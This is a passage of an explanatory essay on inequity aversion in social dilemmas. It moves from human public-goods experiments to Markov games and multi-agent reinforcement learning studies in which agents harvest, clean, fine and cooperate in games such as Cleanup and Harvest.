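One possible explanation is that selfish people pretend to be fair for a while. Duffy and Muñoz-García (2013) show in *Cooperation and Signaling with Uncertain Social Preferences* that in a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, a selfish player may cooperate at first so that his partner thinks he cares about fairness. Suppose two rounds remain, and in the last round his partner will either copy his current move or defect regardless. Cooperating now lowers his payoff by 0.25, but if his partner copies him, he gains 0.75 by defecting in the last round. He should therefore cooperate now if the chance of being copied is at least 1/3.

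In this way, a few fair-minded people could keep many selfish ones cooperating until near the end. But selfish players who are pretending to be fair-minded should stop cooperating late and suddenly, whereas contributions to public goods usually start falling early. Contributions also fell in Zurich when the groups changed every round, which gave players almost no reason to build a good reputation.

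Conditional cooperation provides another explanation. If people match what others gave in the previous round, even one free rider can reduce what everyone else gives. Suppose three people in a group of four each give the average of what their groupmates gave last time, and the fourth always gives nothing. If the three start by giving 12 tokens each, they each give 8 in the next round, then 5.3, then 3.6.

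Fischbacher and Gächter (2008), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested such explanations by measuring how people wanted to respond to others' contributions in one experiment and using the answers to study their behavior in another. They report that contributions decline mainly because many people want to give a little less than others do. Contributions can therefore fall even in a group without free riders, and everyone may end up giving nothing even though most of them aren't selfish.

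With two players, Fehr and Schmidt's linear model doesn't produce this behavior, but the curved version does. In the linear model, someone with a high enough β matches a partner's contribution exactly, so two such people who start at $10 each can stay there. For the curved version, suppose the dictator from earlier, whose guilt was 0.05 times the square of her lead, plays a two-person public goods game with a marginal return of 0.75. If she gives x dollars less than her partner, she saves 0.25x and finishes x ahead. Her gain after guilt is 0.25x − 0.05x², which is highest when x is $2.50.

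Two people like this each want to give $2.50 less than the other. If each expects the other to repeat last round's contribution, they give $10, then $7.50, then $5, and reach zero in the fifth round. If they worked out the equilibrium in advance, they would give nothing from the start. The gradual decline therefore depends on how people form expectations as well as on their preferences, and Fehr and Schmidt's formula covers only the preferences.

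Confused players could produce a similar decline without any concern for fairness, as they learn that giving less earns them more. They should learn this faster in games where their own contribution affects their earnings more, because the effect is easier to notice. Burton-Chellew and West compared 237 published public goods games in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation* and found that this kind of learning best predicted the speed of decline. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022) reached the same conclusion in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, using an experiment that separated information about payoffs from information about what others gave.

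These findings count against conditional cooperation as the main cause of the decline in the average game. It may still contribute, since people can both learn how the game works and lose patience with free riders.

### Fresh starts and last rounds

Learning alone does not easily explain the restart effect, which James Andreoni reported in 1988. When the experimenter announces more rounds after what players thought was the last one, contributions jump and then fall again. People who had simply learned that contributing doesn't pay should keep giving little.

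A conditional cooperator might see the restart as a chance for everyone to try again, while a selfish player might give generously at first to encourage others to contribute in later rounds. In later experiments designed to separate these motives, the restart effect disappeared when players couldn't see what others gave, and so couldn't influence the group by contributing. That favors the strategic explanation, although a conditional cooperator might also stop giving if she expected others to exploit the secrecy. The effect still occurred when people knew they were playing with computers. Neither fairness nor strategy explains that well, so some of the effect is probably due to confusion.

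Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a more direct test by Ernesto Reuben and Sigrid Suetens. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a random end, players could choose one action to apply if the current round was the last and another if it wasn't. They cooperated more when the game might continue. Few cooperated in the last round, even after learning that their partner had done so. Most cooperation in this experiment was therefore meant to influence the partner's future behavior.

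Neither patience nor the folk theorem can explain why some players in Zurich paid to punish free riders even in the final round.

The difference matters most in groups. Two people who repeat a prisoner's dilemma can punish each other by ceasing to cooperate, and nobody else suffers. In a group that shares a public good, ceasing to cooperate hurts everyone. With the Zurich payoffs, selfish players could in theory sustain full contributions by threatening to stop for good, provided that the chance of another round was at least 0.5. But if one of the four contributed nothing, the other three would each earn 24 tokens a round if they kept contributing and only 20 if they carried out the threat. Costly punishment lets them penalize the free rider alone and keep the public good going. Inequity aversion, or resentment, adds most to an explanation based on long-run self-interest by accounting for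 people's willingness to pay for such punishment.

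## What a payoff table leaves out when actions change the environment

Repetition gives a game a history but leaves its payoffs unchanged. A Markov game also lets the players' actions change the environment, and with it the payoffs. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced such games in 1953, under the name of stochastic games. The version used to study social dilemmas has five parts:

- a set of states, which describe the condition of the environment, such as how many fish are left
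- the actions each player can take
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each possible next state, depending on the current state and everyone's actions
- a reward for each player, which also depends on the state and everyone's actions
- an observation rule, which determines how much of the state each player can see

A player's policy gives the probability of each action for everything the player might observe. Its value is the expected sum of the player's rewards, with later rewards discounted:

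V = expected value of r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward in round t and δ is the discount factor.

A matrix game is a Markov game with one state and one round, as Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* A Markov game with one state and many rounds is a repeated game. Players respond to the history of a repeated game, so we could also call that history its state, but this state would never change the payoffs.

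### A stock that greed destroys

A small invented example shows how much difference the state can make. Two people harvest from a shared stock. While the stock is full, a player who shows restraint gets 2 and a greedy player gets 3, whatever the other does. If either of them is greedy, the stock is depleted from the next round on, and each then gets 1 per round forever. The table for one round with a full stock is:

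| | Player 2 shows restraint | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows restraint** | 2, 2 | 2, 3 |
| **Player 1 is greedy** | 3, 2 | 3, 3 |

A selfish player gets 3 from greed and 2 from restraint, whatever the other player does. Greed is also dominant for an inequity-averse player, for every α and β that Fehr and Schmidt allow. If the other player shows restraint, greed has a utility of 3 − β, which is more than the 2 from restraint because β is below 1. If the other player is greedy, greed gives 3 and restraint gives 2 − α. The table doesn't look like a social dilemma, because mutual greed gives both players the highest payoff in it.

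The picture changes when we count later rounds. Two players who always show restraint get 2/(1 − δ) each. A player who is greedy in the first round gets 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good if

2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/2.

Two selfish players can therefore sustain restraint if both value the next round at least half as much as this one. Depletion has the same effect as grim trigger in a repeated game, except that the punishment happens automatically and the players can't cancel it.

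If δ is 0.9 and each player follows one policy for as long as the stock is full, the total payoffs are:

| | Player 2 shows restraint | Player 2 is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 shows restraint** | 20, 20 | 11, 12 |
| **Player 1 is greedy** | 12, 11 | 12, 12 |

Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual greed, because one player's restraint can't save the stock. Each player's choice therefore depends on how much she trusts the other. A selfish player should show restraint if there is at least an 11% chance that the other will. A player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 needs at least a 19% chance, because she also dislikes ending up with less than the other player.

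Inequity aversion does little to protect this stock. If both players overharvest, they get 3 each and then 1 each, so there is no inequality for them to dislike. Guilt makes it less attractive to be the only greedy player, which lowers the critical δ from 1/2 to (1 − β)/(2 − β), or about 0.29 when β is 0.6. But all the cases this adds have δ below 1/2, where both players would earn more from mutual greed than from mutual restraint.

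The example is deliberately extreme, because the stock never recovers and greed does not reduce the other player's payoff until the next round. In real fisheries, a fisher who takes too much often reduces other people's catch in the same season, and they may resent the difference. But equal overfishing, in which every boat takes too much and earns the same, is a realistic way to ruin a fishery.

### Cooperation as a way of behaving over time

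Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, list five features of real social dilemmas that matrix games leave out:

- They unfold over time.
- Cooperation and defection are properties of policies, not of single actions. A farmer who opens his gate may be stealing water or taking his turn.
- People can cooperate to different degrees.
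- Choices are only partly simultaneous, because one person can see what another is starting to do and react.
- People know only part of the state of the world and of what others are doing.

Some of the games Fehr and Schmidt studied include a few of these features, such as contributions of any size. But in all of them, the experimenter tells players their options, and carrying out a choice takes no skill.

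Leibo and colleagues built two simple video games for artificial agents to study dilemmas in which actions change the environment. The agents used reinforcement learning: they tried different actions and gradually chose more often the ones that led to more reward. Each agent had its own neural network, learned only from its own rewards, and treated the other agent as part of the environment. It saw the part of the map around it and could move, turn, stand still or fire a beam.

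In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 each, and a collected apple grows back after a delay. A player hit twice by the other's beam is out of the game for a while. Hitting someone earns nothing directly, but it gives the attacker time alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly and when a hit player stayed out longer. When apples were very plentiful, a single agent couldn't collect them all, so it had little reason to remove its rival.

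In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them catches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are that close. Agents hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when they didn't have to be as close. Some learned to find each other first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

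Leibo and colleagues then reduced each game to a payoff table. For Gathering, they treated policies learned when apples were plentiful as cooperators and those learned when apples were scarce as defectors. They let these policies play each other and averaged the rewards for each combination. Most of the social dilemmas in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas, and Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas along with other kinds. Someone who knew only the payoffs could therefore use the same model for both games and expect similar behavior.

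But agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behavior is harder to learn in each game. Hitting a moving rival in Gathering takes more skill than picking apples, and coordinating with a partner in Wolfpack takes more skill than hunting alone. A larger network helps an agent learn the harder behavior, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. Changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma wouldn't capture this difference.

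Greater patience (a higher δ) makes cooperation easier to sustain in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but in both of these games, agents with a higher δ defected more. In Gathering, this is probably because an attacker benefits only later, when it has the apples to itself.

This result doesn't contradict the theory of repeated games. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and acted only on what they could currently see, so they couldn't use grim trigger or tit-for-tat. Garrido-Merchán notes that, in general, the cooperation rate of learning agents depends on their memory and discount factor as well as on the game. People remember who cheated them, so we can't assume that more patient people would also defect more. Leibo and colleagues say their model covers at most the part of cooperation that comes from habit.

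### Recognizing a dilemma between policies

Leibo and colleagues call a Markov game a sequential social dilemma if policies that cooperate and policies that defect form a social dilemma when we compare their long-run payoffs. As before, R is the payoff from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and T from defecting on a cooperator, while S is what the exploited cooperator gets. The game is a dilemma if R is greater than both P and S, if 2R is greater than T + S, and if players have at least one of two reasons to defect:

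- greed, if T > R, so that a player gains by exploiting a cooperator
- fear, if P > S, so that a player facing a defector does better by defecting too

A prisoner's dilemma has both fear and greed. The harvest example with δ = 0.9 has R = 20, P = 12, T = 12 and S = 11, so it has fear (P > S) but not greed (T < R). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together. The one-round harvest table isn't a dilemma, because P (3) is greater than R (2).

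To classify a policy as cooperative or defecting, researchers usually have to choose a cut-off on some behavior, such as how often an agent fires its beam. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, instead count a group as fully cooperative if it earns about as much in total as agents trained to maximize the group's reward.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) avoids labels by using the price of anarchy, the highest possible total payoff divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A game is a dilemma if this ratio is above 1. In the harvest example it is 40/24, or about 1.67. This works well when we can list the equilibria, but they are very hard to find in a large Markov game.

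A payoff table needs a dimension for each player, so it becomes unwieldy in larger groups. Hughes and colleagues instead use a Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. It shows what one player gets by cooperating and by defecting, depending on how many of the others cooperate. The accompanying table gives the points for the Zurich public goods game, assuming players contribute either all 20 tokens or none, and for the harvest example with δ = 0.9.

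| Number of others who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods game: payoff from cooperating | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 |
| Public goods game: payoff from defecting | 20 | 28 | 36 | 44 |
| Harvest example: payoff from cooperating | 11 | 20 | – | – |
| Harvest example: payoff from defecting | 12 | 12 | – | – |

Each row would be a line on a diagram. In the public goods game, both lines rise because everyone benefits when one more person contributes. The line for defecting is always 12 higher, so the only equilibrium is at the far left, where nobody cooperates. In the harvest example, the lines cross, so there is an equilibrium at each end.

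The diagram also shows whether there is fear or greed. There is fear if defecting has a higher payoff than cooperating on the left, where few others cooperate, and greed if it has a higher payoff on the right, where many do. For a group to face a dilemma, cooperating when everyone else does must also have a higher payoff than universal defection and than being the only cooperator.

Hughes and colleagues call a sequential social dilemma intertemporal if defecting gives the highest payoff over a short enough period, whatever the others do. The harvest example is one, because a greedy harvester gets more in the first round and the losses come later. Skipping a season's maintenance on an irrigation canal is another. In these cases, people may fail to cooperate because they don't notice or care enough about what happens later, even if they trust their neighbors completely.

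### The case for tables

A payoff table can still represent a changing environment, or any other finite game, if each row and column stands for a complete plan. The second harvest table does this for two simple plans, and it correctly shows the dilemma and its equilibria. The first table was wrong because it included only one round.

However, a complete table soon becomes too large to use. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of Kuhn poker, a game with three cards and at most one bet. Each player has six situations to plan for and two options in each, which makes 64 plans per player and a table with 4,096 cells. An episode of Gathering lasts 1,000 steps, with eight actions available at each. Even counting only the plans that ignore everything the player sees, there are 8¹⁰⁰⁰, a number with 904 digits. A complete table also leaves out the order of moves, so some of its Nash equilibria depend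 on empty threats.

Researchers can keep the table to a manageable size by including only some of the plans. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of work in which researchers simulated selected strategies against each other, estimated the payoffs and analyzed the resulting table. Researchers have used this method for auctions, markets and computer security, and Leibo and colleagues' tables are another example. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a version that preserves the order of moves by estimating a game tree instead of a table.

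Game theory can also model changing states directly, although researchers studying the evolution of cooperation were slow to do this. The mathematical biologist Martin Nowak said in the Harvard Gazette's *studying games to understand the evolution of cooperation* (2018) that these researchers assumed people played "the same game with the same payoff matrix" every time.

Hilbe, Simsa, Chatterjee and Nowak (2018) changed this assumption. *Evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* studies players who move between a better and a poorer prisoner's dilemma. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the partner b₁ in the better game or b₂ in the poorer one. The players are in the better game only if both cooperated in the previous round.

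One strategy they examined is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the previous round and defects otherwise. Two players who use this strategy and don't discount the future can sustain cooperation in an ordinary repeated game when b is at least 2c. In the changing game, they need only 2b₁ − b₂ ≥ 2c.

Suppose c is 1, b₁ is 1.8 and b₂ is 1.2. Two cooperators in the better game earn 0.8 each per round, or 2.4 over three rounds. If one of them defects once, he earns 1.8 in that round. Both then defect and earn nothing. In the third round they cooperate again, but they are now in the poorer game and earn only 0.2 each. The defector's total is 2.0, less than the 2.4 he would have earned by cooperating. If they had stayed in the better game throughout, he would have earned 0.8 in the third round, for a total of 2.6, and defecting would have been the better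 choice. Cooperation would also fail if they always played the poorer game. The possibility of losing the better game can sustain cooperation that neither game could sustain by itself.

In Hilbe and colleagues' computer simulations, players copied strategies that earned more. Cooperation often became nearly universal when players could move between two games, even though it was rare when either game was repeated unchanged. The researchers tested all eight rules by which the number of cooperators alone could determine the next game, and cooperation evolved under only two of them. Under both, mutual cooperation led to the better game and mutual defection to the poorer one.

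In a version with four players and five states, cooperation was highest when any defection immediately led to the least valuable state, and lowest when the public good kept its full value whatever players did. Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games*, later studied how cooperation depends on what players know about the state.

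Someone could apply Fehr and Schmidt's formula to what each player has earned by the end of a Markov game, so the objection by Hughes and colleagues that it suits only stateless games is too strong. But it matters when players compare their earnings, because a gap that appears halfway through may later close.

### Where the policies come from

The more serious limitation is that someone must supply the policies before the payoffs can be calculated. The players in Hilbe and colleagues' model already know how to cooperate and defect, and only have to learn when to do each. In an empirical table, the researcher decides which policies to include. *Policy Space Response Oracles* (Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "strategy exploration problem" for the search for a small set of policies that represents the whole game well. If the set lacks a good cooperative policy, the table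 may show no benefit from cooperating even though one exists.

Hughes and colleagues had trouble finding such policies when they wanted to draw a Schelling diagram for a game in which overharvesting stops apples from growing back. To get cooperators, they changed the rules so that some agents couldn't pick apples in sparse areas. The diagram shows that the group would do better if everyone behaved this way, but it doesn't show how agents would learn to do so without the extra rule.

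The payoffs in an empirical table can also change as players learn. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) trained 12 agents in a similar game. Apples grew back faster when more apples were nearby and never grew back in an area that agents had picked clean. An agent could also use a beam to remove another from the game for 25 steps.

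At first the agents moved at random, and apples remained plentiful. After about 900 episodes they picked apples so well that they wiped out the stock, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many as when they moved at random. Their harvests began to recover from about episode 1,500, mainly because they removed one another more often, which left fewer agents picking at any time. A single agent on its own map had learned to harvest sustainably, so the collapse didn't happen simply because agents couldn't learn restraint.

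Perolat and colleagues drew Schelling diagrams at two points in a related experiment, comparing agents that used the beam with agents that didn't. After 500 episodes, each additional non-user reduced everyone else's rewards. After 3,000 episodes, using the beam was dominant, although the group earned most when seven agents didn't use it. Once there were more than five non-users, an additional one helped the agents that used the beam and hurt the other non-users. The rules of the game were the same at both points, but the agents had become more skilled, so "uses the beam" and "doesn't use the beam" described different behavior with different payoffs.

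Group size also matters. Willis and colleagues trained agents in another game of this kind, starting with one agent and adding others one at a time. Groups of two to four kept the apples growing in all five training runs, while groups of five to seven picked all the apples and ended up with very little. In a larger group, each agent bears a smaller share of the future loss from picking an apple. A payoff table could represent that, but it wouldn't show whether agents that had learned restraint in a small group would keep it as the group grew.

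Learning can fail even when players have no conflict of interest. Garrido-Merchán gives an example in which two agents always receive the same payoff and each has three options. They each get 10 if both choose the first option, 6 if both choose the second, and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, they each lose 20, and any other mismatch gives them nothing. Against a partner who is still choosing at random, the three options earn −3.3, −4.7 and 1.3 on average. Agents that learn from these averages settle on the third option and get 4 each instead of 10.

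The same thing can happen in the harvest example. Suppose δ is 0.9 and one player is learning what to do while the other is still choosing at random, and is therefore greedy half the time. If the learner always shows restraint while the stock is full, the value V of doing so satisfies

V = 2 + 0.9 × (½ × V + ½ × 10),

because the stock survives each round with probability one half, and a depleted stock is worth 10. This gives V = 11.8, whereas greed is worth 12. Restraint pays only if the partner is greedy in fewer than about 44% of rounds. Two beginners could therefore both learn to be greedy, although they would get 20 each if they both learned restraint.

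Inequity aversion wouldn't help these beginners if they compared their earnings in each round. Greed would put the learner ahead in half of the cases, which lowers the value of greed by 0.5β. Restraint would eventually leave her behind, in the round when her partner ruined the stock, which lowers the value of restraint by about 0.91α. Since Fehr and Schmidt assume that α is at least as large as β, inequity aversion can only make greed look better relative to restraint.

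## Extending inequity aversion to games that unfold over time

Fehr and Schmidt's formula does not specify the period over which people add up their earnings before comparing them. The choice of period matters in a Markov game, where rewards arrive at different times.

Farmers on the canals around Valencia take turns drawing the water they need, while those further down wait. The distribution of water is extremely unequal in any given hour but can be perfectly equal over a full rotation.

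Changing the period over which inequity-averse people compare earnings can reverse their preferences. Suppose two players with α = 1 and β = 0.6 take turns exploiting each other in the prisoner's dilemma used earlier. In each round, the defector earns 1.75 and is 1 ahead, for a utility of 1.15. The cooperator earns 0.75 and is 1 behind, for a utility of −0.25. If they compare earnings after every round, each averages a utility of 0.45, less than the 1 each would get if both always defected. If they compare only their totals after an even number of rounds, the totals are equal and each averages 1.25, more than under mutual defection.

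Computer scientists who design ways to share resources also have to decide over what period to judge fairness. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, distinguish fairness in the long run, at every moment, at regular intervals and within set bounds. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, compare a planner who considers only the current step with one who adds up everything since the start, and propose a compromise in which older rewards count for less. In their example, Alice is the only participant for ten steps, and then Bob joins. A planner who equalizes lifetime totals may give Bob nearly everything until he catches up, even though Alice's early share took nothing from him.

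It isn't clear over what period people judge fairness. Exley and Kessler found in *Equity Concerns Are Narrowly Framed* that people sometimes apply fairness to one component of a payoff and ignore the rest, even when the components are tokens worth one cent and two cents. People who think that narrowly might also judge each round separately, but the experiments didn't test comparisons over time. Dreber and colleagues' repeated prisoner's dilemmas don't settle this either, since inequity aversion fitted the results poorly under both kinds of accounting.

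### A memory that fades

When Hughes and colleagues adapted the model for learning agents in 2018, they also let older rewards count for less. They gave each player a smoothed reward, updated at every time step:

e(t) = γλ × e(t − 1) + r(t)

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor (δ in earlier sections), and λ is a second number that controls how quickly old rewards fade. At each step, an agent learns from its own reward minus penalties for envy and guilt, which depend on the smoothed rewards:

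uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − (αᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − (βᵢ / (n − 1)) × Σ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

The 2018 paper misprints the last term, using player j's smoothed reward twice and leaving out player i's. As printed, the term would make guilt zero. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct version.

Demir and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, so a past reward loses about 11% of its weight at each step and half of it after six. When two players take turns exploiting each other, the gap between them settles at about 0.53, favoring each player in turn, because each new gap of 1 partly cancels what remains of the old one. If the same player came out 1 ahead in every round, the gap would grow to about 9.2. The table shows the resulting value of taking turns, which has to be above 1 to beat mutual defection.

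| How the players count inequality | Average utility from taking turns |
|---|---|
| After every round | 0.45 |
| With smoothed rewards | 0.83 |
| With smoothed rewards, and α and β divided by 9.2 | 1.20 |
| Once, at the end | 1.25 |

In the third row, a lasting lead of 1 lowers utility each round by as much as it would in the original formula, so smoothing comes close to whole-run accounting. In the second row, the players still prefer mutual defection because α and β apply to a larger quantity than they were meant for.

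The same accumulation makes Hughes and colleagues' parameters hard to compare with human ones. They got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05, whereas Nunnari and Pozzi's human averages are 0.47 and 0.33. An agent that eats an apple keeps it in its smoothed reward for many steps and can be penalized at each of them. With Demir and colleagues' settings, the penalties for a one-apple lead add up to 9.2 times β, so a β of 0.05 works like 0.46 and an α of 5 works like 46. With a slower fade of 2.5% per step, which some of the same researchers used in a later paper, the equivalents would be 2 and 200. The guilt (β) might therefore be fairly ordinary or higher than Fehr and Schmidt allow, but the envy (α) is far outside the human range in either case.

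A fading memory also has practical advantages. Kumar and Yeoh prove that a smoothed reward can't exceed the largest possible reward divided by one minus the fading factor, whereas a running total grows for as long as the game lasts. In their experiments, a learning agent found fair policies with a fading memory but failed with a perfect one as the game got longer. But fast fading hides slow turn-taking. If agents rotated an unpaid job every 100 steps, a memory that halves every six steps would make the current worker look as badly off as someone who had to do the job forever.

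### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested their agents in two video games, each with five players and 1,000 steps per episode. The agents learned independently and saw only part of the map, as in Leibo and colleagues' games, but they could also observe everyone's smoothed reward. An apple gave a reward of 1 in both games.

In Cleanup, apples grow in a field away from a river. As waste builds up in the river, the apples grow more slowly, and they stop growing once it covers 40% of the river. Each episode starts at that level of waste. Agents can remove waste, but this earns them no reward and keeps them away from the apples. Cleanup is a public goods problem, much like maintaining a canal.

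Harvest resembles Perolat and colleagues' game, in which apples grow back faster near other apples. An empty spot has a 5% chance per step of growing an apple if at least three apples are close by, 2% if two are, 0.5% if one is, and no chance if none are.

Agents could also fine each other in both games. A fine reduced the reward of the agent that imposed it by 1 and its target's by 50, a much higher ratio than in Herrmann and colleagues' experiment in 16 cities, where spending one token removed only three from the target. At 3 to 1, Fehr and Schmidt's one-shot condition implies that a lone enforcer in a group of five would never punish, however envious. At 50 to 1, an α of about 0.09 would be enough to make punishing worthwhile.

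Agents that learned only from their own apples did badly in both games. The effects of envy and guilt depended on the game:

- In Cleanup, guilt helped and envy didn't. In groups of five agents with guilt, two consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group collected many apples. This worked only if enough of the agents had guilt.
- In Harvest, guilt helped a little and envy helped much more. A single envious agent among five could keep the apples growing by fining those that picked too many. But the fines destroyed a large part of what the group gained, so its total reward rose much less than the number of apples it ate.

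Hughes and colleagues explain the difference by what agents can learn from each penalty. In Cleanup, an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its guilt by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. A free rider doesn't learn how to clean from being fined. In Harvest, an agent's guilt varies with the arrangement of the apples and is a poor signal of whether it is harvesting sustainably, whereas agents are fined just as they overharvest.

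### Changed incentives or easier learning

Hughes and colleagues propose that inequity aversion helps in two ways. It changes incentives, because guilt makes defecting less attractive and envy gives agents a reason to punish defectors. It also makes learning easier. An agent that picks the last apple in an area is rewarded at once, but the loss comes much later and is hard to connect with that apple. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the problem of temporal credit assignment. Guilt and fines lower the agent's reward soon after the act, which Hughes and colleagues compare to an "early warning system".

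To test the second mechanism, they delayed the envy and guilt penalties. The benefit of guilt in Cleanup disappeared, and so did the benefit of envy in Harvest. This is good evidence that timing matters, because apart from discounting, a delay leaves the total penalty almost unchanged. An agent that understood the game perfectly would have nearly the same reasons to cooperate. But these agents had to learn from experience, and a late penalty punishes whatever they are doing when it arrives.

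Hughes and colleagues' mathematical argument that incentives change is weaker. Suppose that in the short run each cooperator gets c, each defector gets a larger amount d, and a share p of a large group cooperates. A defector gains d − c by defecting but feels guilt of β × p × (d − c). Guilt outweighs the gain only if βp is above 1, which is impossible because Fehr and Schmidt require β to be below 1. Hughes and colleagues draw a diagram in which guilt makes cooperating better in the short run, so they implicitly assume a β above 1.

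Smoothing could supply that weight, but with β = 0.05 it would have to multiply the penalty by more than 20, which requires rewards to fade by less than 5% per step. A smaller penalty may also work, because cooperating brings the agent more apples later on, so guilt doesn't have to outweigh the whole short-term gain. In either case, the agents' success in Cleanup doesn't show that guilt of ordinary human strength would be enough.

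Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that agents with guilt are "quite exploitable", because an agent without guilt can stay in the orchard while the others clean. The machine learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published reviews alongside the paper, and one reviewer asked what the agents were for. The reviewer asked why a designer who controls all the agents wouldn't simply train them to maximize the group's reward, and whether guilt is a liability if the designer controls only some of them. If the aim is to study evolution, the reviewer wanted to know how each type of agent fares in a mixed group.

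In a supplement to the paper, Hughes and colleagues answer that training on the group's reward assumes away the question they want to study, how individuals come to cooperate. It also makes learning harder, because an agent can receive a high reward for what others did and learn nothing useful from it. They left the question about evolution open.

### Motives that evolve

In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) replaced the Fehr-Schmidt penalties with a small neural network that turned everyone's smoothed rewards into an additional reward for each agent. The agents learned within their lifetimes, while the networks evolved over a longer period by copying and mutation.

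Without such a network, groups of five earned about 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest. When each agent had its own network and met random partners, evolution didn't help in Cleanup and helped only moderately in Harvest, because it favored selfish networks. Cooperation evolved when cooperative agents mostly played with each other. It also evolved when all five agents in a group shared one network and networks spread according to the group's total earnings. These groups did about as well as agents with hand-designed inequity aversion.

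This supports the reviewer's worry. Selection that acts on individuals who meet at random can work against a motive like guilt, even if the motive benefits the group. Agents with the motive need some form of protection, and in the most successful version every agent in the group had the same motive by design.

The networks that evolved in the two games also differed. Wang and colleagues interpret the Cleanup result as agents simply finding other agents' rewards rewarding, which is closer to altruism than to inequity aversion. In Harvest, the network had two large weights with opposite signs, perhaps because agents had to respond when others overharvested.

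### Aiming for equal shares

In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) gave each agent a target ratio between the average reward of the others and its own. They expressed the ratio as an angle, where 0° means everything for oneself, 45° means equal rewards and 90° means everything for the others. An agent lost utility in proportion to the difference between its target and the actual angle. Unlike in Fehr and Schmidt's model, only the ratio matters, so having 2 apples when the others average 1 is as bad as having 200 when they average 100.

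They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five for each episode of Cleanup or a version of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. In the table, an equality score of 1 means every agent earned the same reward.

| Targets in the population | Harvest: total reward | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total reward | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
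| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

McKee and colleagues liken the 45° agents to inequity-averse ones. In Harvest, the 45° agents earned almost equal rewards, but less than half as much as the altruists. As in the earlier example of a shared stock, when all agents overharvest equally, there is no inequality for them to dislike.

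In all-altruist populations, each agent wanted the others to have the reward, but someone still had to eat the apples. A few agents ate most of them while the rest did the work, which explains the low equality scores. Mixed populations avoided this and did best in Cleanup.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to the 45° agents, whose target is equality. McKee and colleagues chose the target weight that worked best for 90° agents, then used it for all agents. A different weight might have suited the 45° agents better.

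In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with a faster implementation of these games, though they tuned the strength in the same way. In their version of Cleanup, 45° agents earned 51 and 90° agents earned 1,411. In one version of Harvest, 0° agents earned 80, 45° agents earned 68, and 90° agents earned 255.

They also tried plain reward sharing, in which an agent counts some or all of each other agent's reward as its own. Cleanup groups earned nothing without sharing, 1,780 when agents valued others' rewards half as much as their own, and 970 when they valued them equally. Some self-interest evidently helps an agent learn which of its own actions are useful. In Harvest, though, equal valuation did best, with groups earning 420, compared with 283 when agents valued others' rewards half as much.

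### Agents with unequal prospects

The agents in all these experiments had the same abilities and could earn the same rewards, so if one was ahead, it had probably been lucky or taken more than its share. Demir and colleagues studied what happens when some agents earn more even though they all behave the same way.

They illustrate the problem with a prisoner's dilemma in which prisoner 2 has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table gives each prisoner's sentence in years, with prisoner 1's first.

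| | Prisoner 2 cooperates | Prisoner 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner 1 cooperates** | 1, 6 | 3, 5 |
| **Prisoner 1 defects** | 0, 8 | 2, 7 |

With selfish players, this is an ordinary dilemma. Suppose instead that both prisoners have α = 1 and β = 0.6. If prisoner 1 cooperates, defecting shortens prisoner 2's sentence by one year and reduces the gap between their sentences from five years to two, so the benefit of defecting rises from 1 to 4. Prisoner 1 feels so guilty about his shorter sentence that he cooperates whatever prisoner 2 does. In the only equilibrium, prisoner 1 cooperates and prisoner 2 defects, which makes their sentences more equal but their combined sentence longer than if both had cooperated.

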